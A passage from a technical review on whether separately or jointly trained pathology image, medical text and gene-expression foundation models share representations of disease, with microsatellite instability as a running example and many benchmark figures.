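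These results provide little evidence about foundation models, however. For the blood cells, the researchers used standard statistical methods to condense the RNA data to 50 main directions of variation and the chromatin data to 50 topics. The kidney cancer test used a pathology foundation model, H-optimus-0, for the images, but a similar statistical summary for gene expression. Only the MRI and CT tests used a pretrained network for both sides of the comparison, and their errors were close to chance.

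In the kidney cancer test, an error of 0.369 means that about 27,000 of the 74,220 tissue spots were typically closer than the true match. This is better than chance but far too imprecise to find a particular spot's expression profile. Some of the agreement could also be technical. The researchers split the spots at random, so spots from the same slide could appear on both sides of the split, and any effect of slide preparation on both the image and the RNA would help line them up.

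CKA predicts the error only imperfectly. The kidney cancer data had a CKA of 0.62, about the same as brain scans from different people, which had an error of only 0.033. RNA and surface proteins had the highest CKA in the table, but their error varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.13. CKA also requires paired samples, so researchers without them can't use it to decide whether GeoWarP is likely to work.

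Raw neighbourhood agreement is even less reliable when the collections differ in size, because chance agreement is higher in smaller collections. The glioma test had only 123 pairs, so its score of 0.14 compares with a chance level of 10/122, or 0.08. RNA and chromatin in cell lines scored only 0.04, but with 1,047 pairs the chance level was 0.01. The cell line score is therefore better relative to chance, which matches its much lower error.

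Despite the near-chance results for MRI and CT, the models probably share a little geometry, though too little for GeoWarP to use. Schnaus and colleagues used a version of CKA that averages 0 for shuffled pairs. Shi and colleagues' formula gives these shuffled scores a standard deviation of about 0.01 in samples this small, and the observed values of 0.09 and 0.05 are well above that. Hospital or tumour type could account for the shared geometry. A probe trained on labelled patients might also find a shared concept that has almost no effect on the overall geometry.

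When one model can process both kinds of data, alignment may not require a fitted map. Schnaus and colleagues used a single general image model for brain MRI and CT scans. Centring and scaling the embeddings gave an error of 0.108, compared with 0.253 for GeoWarP. For ordinary CT and cone-beam CT, a related scanning method, the error was 0.048 with centring and scaling and 0.054 with GeoWarP. This approach isn't possible for a slide and a gene expression profile, because they need different models.

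GeoWarP can also produce a neat but wrong alignment. In a typical run on the cell line data, it separated the four cell lines clearly but matched two of them to each other. The same mistake with colorectal cancers could match slides of MSI tumours to the gene expression of a different group. Researchers would need at least a few known pairs to notice the error.

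## Pathology images and medical text

If separately trained models converge on the same representation of disease, an image model and a text model should broadly agree about which patients are alike. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested this with 18 public image models and seven public text models, using only chest X-rays and their reports. They also compared the image models with one another on five kinds of medical image, including tissue tiles, and trained 101 more image models to find out what makes two models agree.

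### Few shared neighbours

The researchers measured neighbourhood agreement, the share of a sample's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. These results are for 2,500 samples and ten neighbours:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two image models, tissue tiles | 0.300 |
| Two image models, chest X-rays | 0.091 |
| Image model and untrained network, chest X-rays | 0.036 |
| Image model and text model, chest X-rays and their reports | 0.013 |
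| Untrained network and text model, chest X-rays and their reports | 0.008 |
| Chance | 0.004 |

Two image models had about three of a tissue tile's ten neighbours in common, while an image model and a text model had roughly one neighbour in common for every eight patients.

As with tumour types in the earlier example, models that share only a division of the samples into groups score about the chance level multiplied by the number of groups. The X-rays with reports came from two hospitals, so models that shared only information about the hospital would score 0.008, the same as the untrained network. Models that shared a division into three groups would score 0.012. The trained image models share something with the text models that the untrained network lacks, but it could be as coarse as whether staff took the X-ray at the bedside.

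By the same calculation, the tissue result is much stronger. The tiles belonged to 11 classes, such as mucus, muscle and tumour, and models that agreed only on these classes would share 0.044 of their neighbours. Similar training methods probably explain some of the remaining agreement. UNI and Phikon-v2, both trained with a form of self-distillation called DINOv2, shared 0.603 of their neighbours.

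The study measured image-text agreement in radiology, but not between pathology slides and reports. In a pathology archive covering 20 organs, agreement could reach 0.08, six times the radiology figure, even if the models shared no representation of disease. This could happen simply because the organ can be identified from either the slide or the report.

### What makes image models agree

The 101 additional models differed in features such as training method, size and random seed. On chest X-rays, two small models trained by different methods shared 9.1% of their neighbours on average. Two that learned to match X-rays with their reports and differed only in random seed shared 65.3%, about ten times as much as two trained on diagnostic labels.

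The models trained with reports were also the most accurate, with an average AUROC of 82.5% for 14 chest findings, compared with 79.7% for those trained on labels. But across all the chest models compared, agreement did not correlate significantly with accuracy. The researchers suggest that training on 13 labels fixes only the few directions that separate those findings, whereas the other methods constrain the position of every image. They did not test this explanation in the trained models.

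Small models trained on labels again agreed least between seeds on tissue tiles (0.273, against 0.450 to 0.603 for three other methods). The gap nearly disappeared among larger models. The researchers couldn't train tissue models with text because they had no collection of tissue images with both labels and captions.

Nearly all the models in this experiment started from the same pretrained network, so their high agreement is not strong evidence that models converge independently. The random seed also affected agreement more than the choice of training patients did. In one test, two models trained on different patients with the same seed shared 0.780 of their neighbours, while two trained on the same patients with different seeds shared 0.594.

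### Why a classifier can transfer when the neighbours differ

Classifiers could still transfer between image models with few neighbours in common through the linear map described earlier. They kept 0.987 of their original AUROC when the researchers fitted the map on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays. A linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it can change a patient's nearest neighbour. Suppose four patients cover every combination of two findings, a and b, each recorded as 0 or 1. Model A represents a patient as (10a, b) and model B as (a, 10b). The patient with neither finding is nearest to the patient with only b in model A, and to the patient with only a in model B. The other three patients' nearest neighbours also differ between the models, so neighbourhood agreement is 0. But dividing model A's first number by 10 and multiplying its second by 10 gives model B's embedding exactly,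 so any linear classifier transfers without loss.

If the original AUROC is 75%, keeping 0.987 of it preserves about 96% of the advantage over chance. With more X-rays to fit the map, the average loss disappeared.

Some concepts transferred better than others. On a separate collection of bedside X-rays, the average AUROC for detecting whether a finding was present rose from 76.7% to 78.7% after transfer, but the AUROC for identifying which side of the chest it was on fell from 73.0% to 70.5%.

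Nearest neighbours may also be a poor guide to clinical similarity. For each of 300 sets of three X-rays, a radiologist chose which of two was more like the third. The 18 image models matched the radiologist's choice 43% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing, whereas two radiologists agreed on 73 of 100 sets.

A linear map may work less well between images and text, because a report can leave out signs visible in the image, and no map can recover those signs from the text.

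### Training an image model and a text model together

Many pathology models avoid this problem of mismatched spaces by learning from images and text together. The usual method is contrastive training, in which an image encoder and a text encoder learn to give matching pairs similar embeddings. A batch of N pairs contains N correct pairings and N² − N incorrect ones, as *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) explains. For image i, the loss is

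Lᵢ = −log [exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ)]

Here Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and text j, divided by a small number τ called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text out of all N texts. A second loss does the same for choosing the correct image for each text, and training reduces the average of the two.

Suppose a batch has 256 pairs, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to each of the others. The model gives the correct caption a probability of only 1.6% with τ = 0.07, but 98.9% with τ = 0.01. For a given τ, the probability depends only on the gaps between similarities, so a similarity of 0.30 means little on its own.

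Learning any feature that helps the model match an image to its text reduces the loss. In a batch of mixed cancers, recognising the organ rules out most of the candidate texts. If 15 of the 256 pairs come from colorectal cancers, only about two will have microsatellite instability (MSI), so learning to recognise MSI reduces the loss very little. Learning to recognise a hospital's stain and report template may reduce it more.

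CONCH, an early model of this kind, learned from 1.17 million pairs of tiles and captions, according to Li and colleagues. *A Survey on Computational Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that CONCH's image encoder first learned from images alone, and that joint training then combined contrastive learning with caption writing. MUSK also began with unpaired images and text before its two encoders learned from pairs.

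TITAN extends this approach to whole slides. Ding, Wagner and colleagues, in *A multimodal whole-slide foundation model for pathology*, trained it in three stages:

1. The slide encoder learned from 335,645 slides without text.
2. It learned from 423,122 tissue regions with captions written by another AI model.
3. It learned from 182,862 slides paired with pathology reports.

In *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue*, Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues (2026) trained PRISM2 on 2.3 million slides and 14 million question-and-answer pairs derived from 700,000 reports. When prompted with questions, PRISM2 matched or exceeded the balanced accuracy of clinical products for detecting cancer in the prostate, breast and breast lymph nodes.

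### Finding the right report

Retrieval tests whether a model can use a slide to find a report, or a report to find a slide. On 10,108 slide-report pairs from The Cancer Genome Atlas, TITAN found a correct match for 75% of slides when it retrieved a single report (a recall of 0.75). TITAN beat the original PRISM model by an average of 20.5% when searching for reports and 10.5% when searching for slides.

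Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, trained a system called PathSearch on 6,926 slide-report pairs. They counted a result as correct if it had the same diagnostic label as the query, even if it came from a different patient. The first result was correct this often:

| Query → result | Seven cancer types | Prostate, benign or malignant |
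|---|---|---|
| Slide → slide | 91.4% | 83.9% |
| Slide → report | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| Report → slide | 88.8% | 81.2% |
| Report → report | 92.4% | 99.8% |

The first column covers lung, kidney and breast cancers from the same public collection as the training data, though from different patients. The prostate slides came from an outside hospital. A result of about 80% is much less impressive with only two possible labels than it would be for finding one particular report among thousands. It also doesn't show whether the model can match a finer feature such as MSI.

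The loss directly rewards aligning slides with reports, so these results show that a model can learn the alignment, but not that it arose independently. In TITAN, the paired text contributed more to classifying slides from text descriptions than the slide encoder's earlier, image-only training did. Omitting the report stage reduced accuracy by 7.3%, while omitting the image-only stage reduced it by only 0.4%.

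An image-only training stage may still be influenced by text. For example, TITAN's slide encoder takes in tile features from CONCH v1.5, an extended version of CONCH, whose training included captions. Researchers looking for independent agreement between images and text need to check how every part of an image model was trained, including its tile encoder.

### Linking two models that never trained together

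A stronger test is to freeze two separately trained models and train only the connection between them. *ReLATE* (Kim, Hong and Park, 2026) did this with UNI, trained on tissue images, and PubMedBERT, trained on biomedical text, using 220,318 pairs of images and captions.

ReLATE gives each model its own set of reference points, called anchors. It measures how similar each image patch or word is to every anchor, then combines these similarities into one number per anchor. Contrastive training moves the anchors to make each number for an image match the corresponding number for its caption, but leaves both models unchanged.

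The researchers then tested whether the linked models could classify tissue from written class names, without labelled images. On a public colorectal tissue dataset, the linked models reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 79.9% for MUSK, the best of the jointly trained pathology models. On two other datasets, ReLATE performed about as well as the best of those jointly trained models.

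This is better evidence of shared concepts than TITAN's results, because neither UNI nor PubMedBERT could change to fit the other. UNI must already have separated the tissue types, and the link only had to learn which words went with them. But the link has some freedom too. With 512 anchors per model, as in the main experiments on everyday photographs, it would have about 918,000 adjustable parameters. Replacing UNI with an untrained network and refitting the anchors would be a useful control. The result also concerns broad tissue types that captions often name, so it may not hold for MSI.

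### Reports, captions and lists of diseases

Pathology and biomedical language processing use some of the same texts, which describe disease in different ways. Reports often include test results, measurements and history, whereas captions more often point out a visible feature. A model trained on captions therefore has more chances to learn what mucus or lymphocytes look like, while a model trained on reports may learn more about diagnoses.

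Disease ontologies provide another link. These are structured lists of diseases, their synonyms and the relations between them, such as colon adenocarcinoma being a kind of colon cancer. *FFM-CP* (2026) notes that some pathology text encoders use an ontology, while others are ordinary text encoders trained with images. It also warns that different models can represent the same class description differently, so a text embedding from one model can't simply serve as a label in another.

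SapBERT, one of the seven text models in the chest X-ray study, is designed to link different names for the same biomedical entity. A term encoder like this could help researchers group "MSI-high" with "mismatch repair deficient", which a simple word search would not connect. Matching synonyms is not enough, though, because "loss of MLH1" is evidence of mismatch repair deficiency rather than another name for it.

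### Naming image features with words

Researchers can try to name an image feature in a jointly trained model by finding the terms whose embeddings are most similar to it. This is much faster than asking a pathologist to examine each feature's tiles, but the names may be wrong.

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* used 989 terms from image captions to describe what slide classifiers had learned about 11 tumour classes. It compared each description with one based on the medical literature and checked by a pathologist. The F1 score combines the share of a description's statements that were correct with the share of known features it included.

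| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random terms | 0.09 |
| Similarity to every term | 0.11 |
| The 25 most similar terms for each tile | 0.31 |
| Sparse combination of terms for each tile | 0.47 |
| Sparse combination of terms for the whole slide | 0.50 |

Using the similarities to all the terms was no better than choosing terms at random. Many related terms have similar embeddings, so a tile that resembles one of them appears to resemble them all. The sparse method instead looks for a short list of terms that together reproduce the image embedding z:

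minimise ‖Cx − z‖² + 2λ Σ xⱼ, with every xⱼ ≥ 0

Each column of C is the embedding of one term, and xⱼ is the amount of term j in the combination. Increasing λ leaves fewer terms in the combination. Unlike in a sparse autoencoder, the directions already have names, and the terms are fitted to the image together, so the weight of each depends on the others. Before fitting, the researchers subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average term embedding from each term embedding. Joint training tends to leave images and text in separate regions of the space, and without this step the gap between them would distort the fit.

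Even the best method was wrong fairly often. For colorectal cancers with MSI, it scored 0.43, and only 0.27 on a small outside collection. Scores also depended heavily on the model, averaging 0.50 with PathGen-CLIP-L, 0.27 with MUSK and 0.22 with CONCH, although classifiers built on all three had average AUROCs above 86%. A model's features can therefore support accurate predictions even when the names assigned to them are poor.

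Some errors came from the text embeddings. PathGen-CLIP-L gave nearly identical embeddings to "clear nucleus" and "corp rond", which mean different things. The most common error was a feature that doesn't belong in the organ being examined. For example, the description of head and neck cancers caused by human papillomavirus included a comparison to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer.

Naming features in an image-only model requires another approach, because the model has no text encoder. Yoshai and Shaked (2026), in *CAPTOR*, count words in captions instead. They sort the patches from all the captioned images into K clusters and record what share of each image falls into each cluster. For term t and cluster k, they calculate

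s = (average share when the caption mentions t − average share when it doesn't) / standard deviation of the share

A high score means that cluster k takes up more of the image when the caption contains the term. For example, if the cluster is larger in images whose captions mention "necrosis", the method associates it with necrosis. Shuffling the captions shows how high the scores would be by chance.

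The researchers checked the names against experts' outlines of tissue types in breast cancer. They scored overlap by dividing the area that both the method and the experts assigned to a tissue by the area that either assigned to it. With 32,463 captions, the average overlap was 0.456 for UNI, compared with 0.324 for the best alternative that used CONCH's own text encoder. Most of the benefit came from grouping similar patches rather than counting words. Using CONCH's text encoder to name the clusters in CONCH's image embeddings worked about as well as counting words (0.495 against 0.497).

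This is good evidence that UNI, which was trained without text, separates tissue in ways that match pathologists' vocabulary. It doesn't show that UNI shares those concepts with a text model, because the method doesn't use one.

In lung cancer, the method mislabelled 48% of the supporting tissue around tumours as "tumour" when it used CONCH's image encoder. The clusters separated the two tissues reasonably well, but the captions often used "tumour" for the whole lesion. A feature can therefore be sound even if its name is wrong, and comparing only names could make two models appear to disagree.

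Counting would be especially unreliable for MSI because reports often mention MLH1 only to state that it is intact. Yoshai and Shaked did not test negation.

### When the report contains the answer

When a pathology report states the MSI result, a probe on the text model can detect the stated result, while a probe on the image model has to predict it from the tissue. Comparing the two probes is then nearly the same as comparing the image probe with the laboratory labels.

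The PathSearch results probably show the same effect with a different diagnosis. On the prostate task, report-to-report search found the correct label 99.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for slide-to-slide search. The simplest explanation is that the reports state whether the tissue is malignant.

Researchers can mask the result before giving the report to the text model, but this changes the question that the test answers.

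| Text given to the model | What the text probe can use | What agreement with the image model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The stated MSI result | The image model can predict the test result |
| Report without the result | Tumour appearance, location and patient history | Both models represent features that accompany MSI |
| Description of the tissue only | Signs such as mucus and lymphocytes | Both models represent some of the same visible signs |

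Suppose the only useful sign left after masking is mucus, and reports mention it for 40% of tumours with MSI and 10% of the others. A probe that relied on this sign would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.40 − 0.10)/2 = 65%, even if the full reports allowed a perfect score. Masking would have removed most of the evidence from the text model's input, so the drop wouldn't mean that the model had failed to represent MSI. Any remaining agreement with the image model might reflect a shared concept of mucus rather than MSI.

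Masking has to remove more than the term "MSI". The results for the four repair proteins also reveal MSI status, and so may a follow-up test for MLH1 methylation, a mention of inherited cancer or a recommendation for immunotherapy. Researchers should mask positive and negative reports in the same way, because gaps that appear only in positive reports would themselves indicate MSI. They also need to refit the probe on the masked reports, or it may fail only because the text is unfamiliar. Masking a similar amount of unrelated text would show how much of the drop in performance comes from damaging the report.

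No study described here measures how masking an MSI result changes agreement between an image model and a text model. Ding and colleagues suggest separating tissue descriptions from molecular findings in reports, but their aim is to improve training. The study that named features with 989 terms took a related precaution by excluding diagnoses such as "carcinoma" from its vocabulary while keeping visible features such as "signet ring cell".

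Masking reports at test time can't undo leakage from joint training. If the training reports stated MSI results, the contrastive loss may have taught the image encoder to find signs of MSI in the slides. Its embeddings would then partly reflect the laboratory test, even for slides without text. To test for independent agreement, researchers would need to mask the training reports as well or use an image model trained without text, such as UNI.

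## Tissue images and gene expression

A pathology report often states the result that researchers hope to predict from the slide. Gene expression avoids this problem because a laboratory measures RNA without anyone interpreting the tissue's appearance. Spatial transcriptomics measures gene expression at known positions in a tissue section, so researchers can also pair small patches of tissue with the RNA measured in them.

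### Pairing a patch with its gene counts

In Visium, the most common method, the tissue's RNA sticks to a grid of spots, each with a DNA barcode that records its position. The laboratory also stains and scans the section, so software can crop the image around each spot and pair the crop with the spot's gene counts. In the layout that *HIFI* (2026) imitates, the spots are 55 micrometres wide and their centres are 100 micrometres apart, so they cover only about a quarter of the tissue. One spot usually holds several cells, often of different types, so *HEIST* (2025), an expression model for spatial data, excludes Visium from its training data.

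Xenium, a newer method, uses a microscope to record the position of each RNA molecule it detects. Researchers can then count the RNA molecules from each gene in a patch of any size, or even in one cell. Xenium detects only a panel of genes chosen in advance, usually a few hundred and at most about 5,000, while Visium covers nearly all genes.

Bulk sequencing loses these positions. For a tumour with microsatellite instability (MSI), a bulk profile might show high immune activity, but not whether the lymphocytes were among the tumour cells or around the tumour's edge. Bulk sequencing also gives one pair per sample, whereas a Visium slide can give thousands. But as with ST-Align, the number of pairs overstates the amount of independent data. The 723,250 training pairs in *Towards Spatial Transcriptomics-driven Pathology Foundation Models*, by Hemker, Song and colleagues (2026), came from only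 353 patient samples.

The quality of the RNA data strongly affects how well an image appears to predict it. *Impact of data quality on deep learning prediction of spatial transcriptomics* (Hallinan, Lucas and Fan, 2026) compared Visium and Xenium on neighbouring sections of one breast cancer, using the same kind of network to predict the expression of 306 genes from image patches. The average correlation between predicted and measured expression was 0.715 with Xenium data and 0.519 with Visium data. Part of the gap came from Xenium's sharper image, but when both networks used the Visium image, Xenium's RNA data still gave a higher correlation (0.605).

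To find out why, the researchers degraded the Xenium data. Wherever Visium had counted one molecule or none, they set the Xenium count to zero, and the correlation fell to about the Visium level. Adding random noise also lowered it. They then tried to repair the Visium data by estimating the missing counts from similar patches and genes. This raised the correlation on test patches from the same section but lowered it on another section, so the estimates probably added patterns that weren't in the tissue.

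Missing counts are common. *3D-Guided Scalable Flow Matching for Generating Volumetric Tissue Spatial Transcriptomics* (2025) describes three datasets in which the share of zeros ranged from 14% to 81%. The sparsest had fewer than 29 detected genes per spot. As in single-cell data, a silenced MLH1 gene can therefore look the same as an active one that the method missed. If a Xenium panel doesn't include MLH1, the data can show only the indirect effects of MSI, such as the immune response.

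### A high score without an image

Published correlations can also look impressive for a reason unrelated to the image. In *Is H&E Image-to-Spatial Transcriptomics Simpler Than It Looks?*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) tested predictors on ten organs from HEST-1k, a public collection of slides with spatial expression data. (H&E stands for haematoxylin and eosin, the standard stain.) They kept all of each patient's data in either the training set or the test set.

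One predictor ignored the image and assigned each gene its average value from the training data at every spot. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured values when all spots and 500 genes were pooled, because some genes are much more active than others everywhere. A linear predictor fitted on embeddings from the image model UNI reached 0.72, but its correlation averaged only 0.14 when calculated separately for each gene.

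They also measured how well the predictions captured variation within a slide:

R² = 1 − Σ(ê − e)² / Σe²

Here e is a measured value minus the gene's average on that slide, and ê is the predicted value minus the average prediction. A predictor that gives every spot the same value scores 0. The linear predictor scored −0.04, slightly worse. Giving errors within a slide more weight during fitting raised the score to 0.11, the highest of the nine methods compared.

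These results look much weaker than the correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 in the breast cancer study. The two studies used different genes and measurement methods, but much of the gap probably comes from the test data. Hallinan and colleagues tested on patches from the same section as the training patches, whereas Nguyen and colleagues tested on new patients.

### Image models that never saw gene expression

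If an image model was trained only on slides, any match between its features and gene expression must come from what is visible in the tissue. An early study, *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024), looked for such matches in PLUTO, a model that represents each image patch by 384 numbers.

The researchers first took patches centred on single cells from 816 slides of breast, lung and prostate cancer. For each of the 384 numbers, they compared patches with high and low values. Most of the numbers reflected several properties at once. Number 27, for example, was higher for large, rounded cells on a purple background. Linear combinations of the numbers worked better, predicting the size, shape, colour and orientation of the central nucleus with correlations of 0.51 to 0.91. A predictor fitted on breast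 cancer did about as well on prostate cancer as one fitted on prostate cancer.

They then used spatial expression data from three tumours to test predictions for two genes with known patterns. COL1A2, which helps make collagen, is active mainly in the supporting tissue (stroma), while WFDC2 is active in some tumour cells. Predictions of COL1A2 from a model fitted on a breast cancer had a correlation of 0.831 with the measured values in an ovarian cancer. Predictions of WFDC2 from a model fitted on the ovarian cancer had a correlation of 0.528 with the measured values in a womb cancer. Number 147 in the embedding raised the prediction for WFDC2 and lowered it for COL1A2. In the earlier slides, the same number had separated tumour cells from stroma.

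Testing on a different organ is a good control, because a predictor that had only memorised one tumour's colours would probably have failed. But the evidence covers only two genes and a few samples. Both results could also come from a single distinction between tumour and stroma, which number 147 seems to represent.

Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*. They compared eight pathology models and three models trained on ordinary photographs, using 112,056 patches from 27 Xenium sections of 13 organs. For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder on 1.29 million patches without expression data, then sorted its features into 3,000 groups so that every model had the same number of chances to find a match.

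On the expression side, they defined 52 "cell identities", such as plasma cells, by marker genes from published studies. A pathologist checked that each identity appeared in plausible places on the slides. For each identity, the benchmark finds the feature group with the highest score:

score = ρ − 3U

The correlation ρ measures how closely the group's activity follows the marker genes from patch to patch. The impurity U measures how much the group also follows other identities, beyond what the overlap between identities would explain. Suppose a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, and plasma cells have a correlation of 0.5 with T cells. The overlap alone would give the group a correlation of 0.3 with T cells, so only the part above 0.3 counts as impurity. Without a penalty for impurity, the 52 identities matched only 34 to 43 different groups, because some groups followed several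 kinds of cell that occur together. The penalty raised the number of different groups to between 46 and 51.

The pathology models scored 0.299 to 0.371 and the photograph models 0.214 to 0.232. A model's score varied little across five training runs with different random seeds (a standard deviation of at most 0.014), and changing the dictionary size or the number of active features barely altered the ranking. The researchers also fitted supervised probes for 27 of the cell identities and tested them on held-out sections. The probes ranked the models in a similar order but had higher correlations than the feature groups (0.33 to 0.54 compared with 0.21 to 0.37). A model's information about a cell identity therefore often extends beyond a single feature group.

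Results varied widely between cell identities. For the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, the average correlation was 0.57 for pathology models and 0.09 for photograph models. Both kinds of model tracked T cells fairly well, so even a model with no pathology training can pick up part of the immune response in MSI. No model tracked mast cells or one type of natural killer cell, for which the pathology models averaged 0.02 to 0.04. By the formula given earlier, the best of 3,000 groups would reach a correlation of about 0.02 by chance on a typical identity's 29,000 patches, and more if neighbouring patches are alike.

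BioScore compares image models with measured gene expression and doesn't use an expression model. It can show that an image model represents plasma cells, but not that an expression model such as Geneformer represents them in a matching way. To test this, researchers would need to run an expression model on the same patches and look for features that track the same cells.

Muench, Thielmann and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanation of gene expression prediction from H&E images*, start from the prediction instead. Their network, trained on data from HEST-1k, predicts spatial gene expression in colorectal cancer. They apply layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides the predicted value among the parts that produced it. A sparse autoencoder groups these contributions into visual concepts, which the researchers can link to gene activity.

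Grouping by relevance differs from grouping by activation because a feature for mucus, for example, may be highly active in a patch but contribute nothing to the prediction of an immune gene. In a comparison of the two approaches, concepts based on relevance were more directly linked to the predictions.

They also used the predicted expression to sort tumours into two molecular subtypes, iCMS2 and iCMS3. The weighted F1 score was 0.872 for positions within the tissue, 0.819 for whole samples and 0.770 for colon cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which is a useful check on outside data. The subtypes are relevant to MSI because most colorectal tumours with MSI belong to iCMS3. But iCMS3 also includes many tumours without MSI, and good classification doesn't show that the visual concepts correctly explain it.

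### Training on images and genes together

Paired data can also be used to change the models. *A visual–omics foundation model to bridge histopathology image with transcriptomics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes OmiCLIP, which was trained on 2.2 million pairs of image patches and Visium gene expression profiles from 1,007 samples. For each spot, the researchers removed genes that are active in nearly all cells, then listed the names of the 50 most active remaining genes in order of activity, as a "sentence". Contrastive training gave each image patch and its gene sentence similar embeddings. Using the order of the genes instead of their counts was meant to reduce differences between laboratories.

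OmiCLIP can label tissue from a list of marker genes, without labelled images. On four public datasets, its F1 scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.96, compared with 0.03 to 0.34 for the general image-text model CLIP. Finding the expression profile that matched an image patch was harder. In four outside studies, the correct profile was in the top 5% of candidates for 11.7% of patches, 2.3 times the 5% expected by chance. OmiCLIP therefore seems to match broad kinds of tissue much better than individual spots.

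Hemker and colleagues developed SEAL, a method for adapting existing pathology models. It first trains a network to compress and rebuild expression profiles. It then adjusts the image model so that its embeddings match those profiles and predict the gene counts. SEAL trains only small matrices added to the image model, which helps the model keep what it learned from images.

The researchers applied SEAL to five image models. On new patients from the same studies as the training data, the average correlation between predicted and measured expression rose by 7.3% to 17.3%, depending on the model. On data from other studies, even the model that improved most gained only 1.33%. Across 18 tasks predicting mutations and other molecular features from whole slides, the average gain was 1.5%. SEAL also made four of the five models less sensitive to the scanner. A simple linear predictor on the original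 Virchow2 embeddings was better at predicting expression than OmiCLIP, which suggests that much of the useful information was already in the image model.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark of Cross-Modal Learning for Histology and Gene Expression* (Gindra, Palla and colleagues, 2025) presents HESCAPE, a benchmark that gives a less favourable picture of joint training. HESCAPE contains about 620,000 Xenium pairs from 54 donors, divided into six datasets by gene panel. The researchers combined five image models with four expression encoders and trained each combination contrastively, keeping the pretrained expression encoders frozen.

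The benchmark measures how often the correct partner is among the first five results. These are the averages over the six datasets for combinations with UNI:

| Expression encoder | Image → genes | Genes → image |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 31.7% | 26.8% |
| Nicheformer, pretrained on single-cell and spatial data | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| DRVI, pretrained on the benchmark's own training data | 40.4% | 42.8% |

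Nicheformer, the only foundation model in the table, did better than the small network when searching from genes to images, but no better from images to genes. This is fairly weak evidence that separately trained image and expression models already have much in common, because a network with no pretraining did nearly as well once it had learned from the pairs. DRVI's advantage probably comes from training on similar data and correcting for differences between batches.

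Gindra and colleagues then tested whether joint training had improved the image models at predicting nine tumour markers from slides. Their abstract reports a consistent improvement, but across all nine markers the four jointly trained models beat their own starting models in only 17 of 36 comparisons. For MSI, the F1 score of the image model Prov-GigaPath rose from 0.484 to 0.558 after training with one gene panel and fell to 0.473 with another. Both jointly trained versions of UNI did worse on MSI than the original. For EGFR mutations in lung cancer, joint training raised Prov-GigaPath's score from 0.149 to 0.299, still below the original UNI's 0.349.

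Some of these markers depend on genes that the panels did not measure. For example, no training panel included TP53, so the image model could learn about TP53 mutations only through other genes.

Joint training also made the image models worse at predicting gene expression. For one model, H0-mini, the average correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.520 on breast tissue and from 0.628 to 0.479 on lung tissue. With the same gene panel, the average correlation fell for all three image models on all four datasets tested. The squared error on breast tissue improved, though, so the models may have predicted the general level of expression better but its pattern worse.

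Gindra and colleagues suspect batch effects. A model can reduce the contrastive loss by matching a laboratory's stain to the technical bias in its RNA data, just as it can by matching a hospital's stain to its report template. In support of this, the image and expression models matched better on datasets where samples from different batches were more similar. But that comparison covers only six datasets, which also differ in organ and number of donors. Another possibility is that contrastive training discards details that help predict expression but aren't needed to tell one pair from another.

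SEAL improved expression prediction while HESCAPE's models got worse, possibly because SEAL was also trained to predict the gene counts. Its training data came from many more patients too. Even so, its gains on outside studies were small, so it may have the same batch problem.

### Blood cells and chromosome changes

Genetic data can also be paired with images of single cells. *Genetically Aligned Patient Representations Improve Hematological Diagnosis* (Dasdelen, Ozlugedik and colleagues, 2026) presents GenBloom, a model that combines images of a patient's white blood cells into one embedding. The researchers first trained it on 794,527 cell images from 1,634 patients, without genetic data, and then aligned it with the genetics of 146 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They recorded gains, losses and fusions of chromosome segments as 1,104 yes-or-no entries and mutations as another 25.

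On 43 new patients, the correct chromosome profile was among the first five results 62% of the time, compared with 23% for random ranking. It came first only 9% of the time, compared with 5% for random ranking. The training objective helps explain this, because it rewards GenBloom for matching a patient's cells with the genetic profiles of other patients in the same disease class, not with the patient's own profile.

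The disease class also complicates the results for single genes. In an outside group of patients, GenBloom identified JAK2 mutations from cell images with an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.42 by chance. But 186 of the 213 patients with the mutation had myeloproliferative neoplasms, a group of blood diseases, so a model could score well just by recognising the disease, as with tumour type and APC mutations. GenBloom links the appearance of blood cells to genetic groups, but it gives little evidence that the cells show a particular mutation. It also gives no evidence about DNA sequence models, because its genetic input is a list of test results.

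### Which disease features leave a visible trace

An image model can share a concept with an expression model only if the concept changes the tissue's appearance. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) ranks genes by how well a model predicts their expression from tissue images. It does this within each of 23 tumour groups, so differences between cancer types can't explain the ranking. Genes for immune activity, supporting tissue and cell division were easier to predict than the typical gene.

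Together with the other results, this suggests a rough order:

| Trace in a stained slide | Features | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Collagen-rich stroma, dividing cells, hormone-producing cells of the pancreas | Gene activity follows visible structures, in some cases across organs |
| Indirect | MSI | Predictors do well but depend on lymphocytes, mucus and gland shape |
| Weak or not found | KRAS mutations in colorectal cancer, mast cells | An AUROC of 65.3% for KRAS with Atlas 2; correlations near chance for mast cells |

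The last row could change with better methods. Vilars and colleagues suggest that many immune cells are too small and scattered to affect the embedding of a 120-micrometre-wide patch much. A different stain or a closer view might reveal them. But a better image model wouldn't help detect a DNA change that doesn't affect the tissue's appearance.

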